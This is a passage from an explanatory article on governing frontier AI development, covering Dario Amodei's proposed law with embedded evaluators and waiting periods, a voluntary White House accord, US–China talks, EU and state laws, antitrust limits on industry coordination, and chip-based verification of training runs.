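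Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But neither man endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, AI evaluators depend on the company's permission. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that developers have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

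On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.

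The other two principles concern speed. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei did not specify the thresholds.

The effect of the waiting period would depend on how much developers rely on their newest models. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months and needs each one to start work on the next. A 90-day wait would extend the time between generations to about seven months, so the company would produce fewer than two a year instead of three. In practice, its staff could keep working with older models, so the delay would be shorter.

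Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic adopted its own waiting period, but only for 14 days. The company is therefore proposing that everyone wait at least four times as long as it is willing to wait alone. One would expect this in a collective action problem, but it also means that Anthropic has so far given up much less than it asks of the industry.

The law's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. But President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and he could veto a bill.

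#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company is expected to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

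The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government auditor or a common testing method. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, one company's audit could be much weaker than another's, and outsiders might not be able to tell.

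Twelve days earlier, Karpf (2026) had questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

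#### The United States and China

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. Nearly all frontier developers are in these two countries, so an agreement between them could cover most of the industry's frontier work. But neither government has promised to limit what its companies build, and the channel depends on each side choosing to report its own failures.

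Neither government seems eager to go further. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and cites the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety, so Chinese officials have some reason to see the plan as a threat.

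#### European and American state law

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can avoid the rules by not offering its models in the EU, but then it loses a large market, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade.

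The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market. A developer that used a powerful model only to build its successor might therefore avoid many of the Act's duties. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Both laws make companies disclose more about what they do, but neither limits how fast they can proceed. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is very little for companies with billions in revenue.

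A company can also meet a law's formal requirements without following them in practice. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and uses a separate one in practice. He doubts that regulators could easily stop a company from gaming its risk reports. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with that law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

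#### Antitrust limits on company agreements

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". American antitrust law applies to competitors who agree to restrict what they sell, even if their reasons are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

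If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, prosecutors or customers could argue that they had illegally restricted competition. Investigators might find the agreement through company emails, or one of the companies might confess in return for leniency. A rival outside the agreement could win their customers during the delay.

Each company can still pause on its own, and companies can lobby together for a law. They can usually share safety research and develop technical standards, provided they do not use this work as a cover for limiting competition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards together while they wait for legislation. An agreement on how fast to train models would be much safer legally if Congress authorised it, and a legal limit would make the agreement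 unnecessary.

#### Verification through chips

Inspectors could use chips to check whether developers are keeping an agreement, because training a frontier model requires so many of them. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that Amodei supports, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted computer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

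Knowing where a chip is isn't enough to tell what it is doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would check that each record from a random sample of chips matched a training run the developer had declared.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 50 chips at random, they have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the developer uses only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to about 40%, and the inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%.

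Shavit's scheme works only for chips that inspectors know about. A country could smuggle chips or make its own, and better training methods may reduce the number needed for a dangerous model. Inspectors would also have to check chips that run finished models, since developers increasingly use those models to build the next generation. The scheme would need chip makers and any country that hosts large data centres to cooperate. Neither the White House accord nor the US–China dialogue provides for such inspections.
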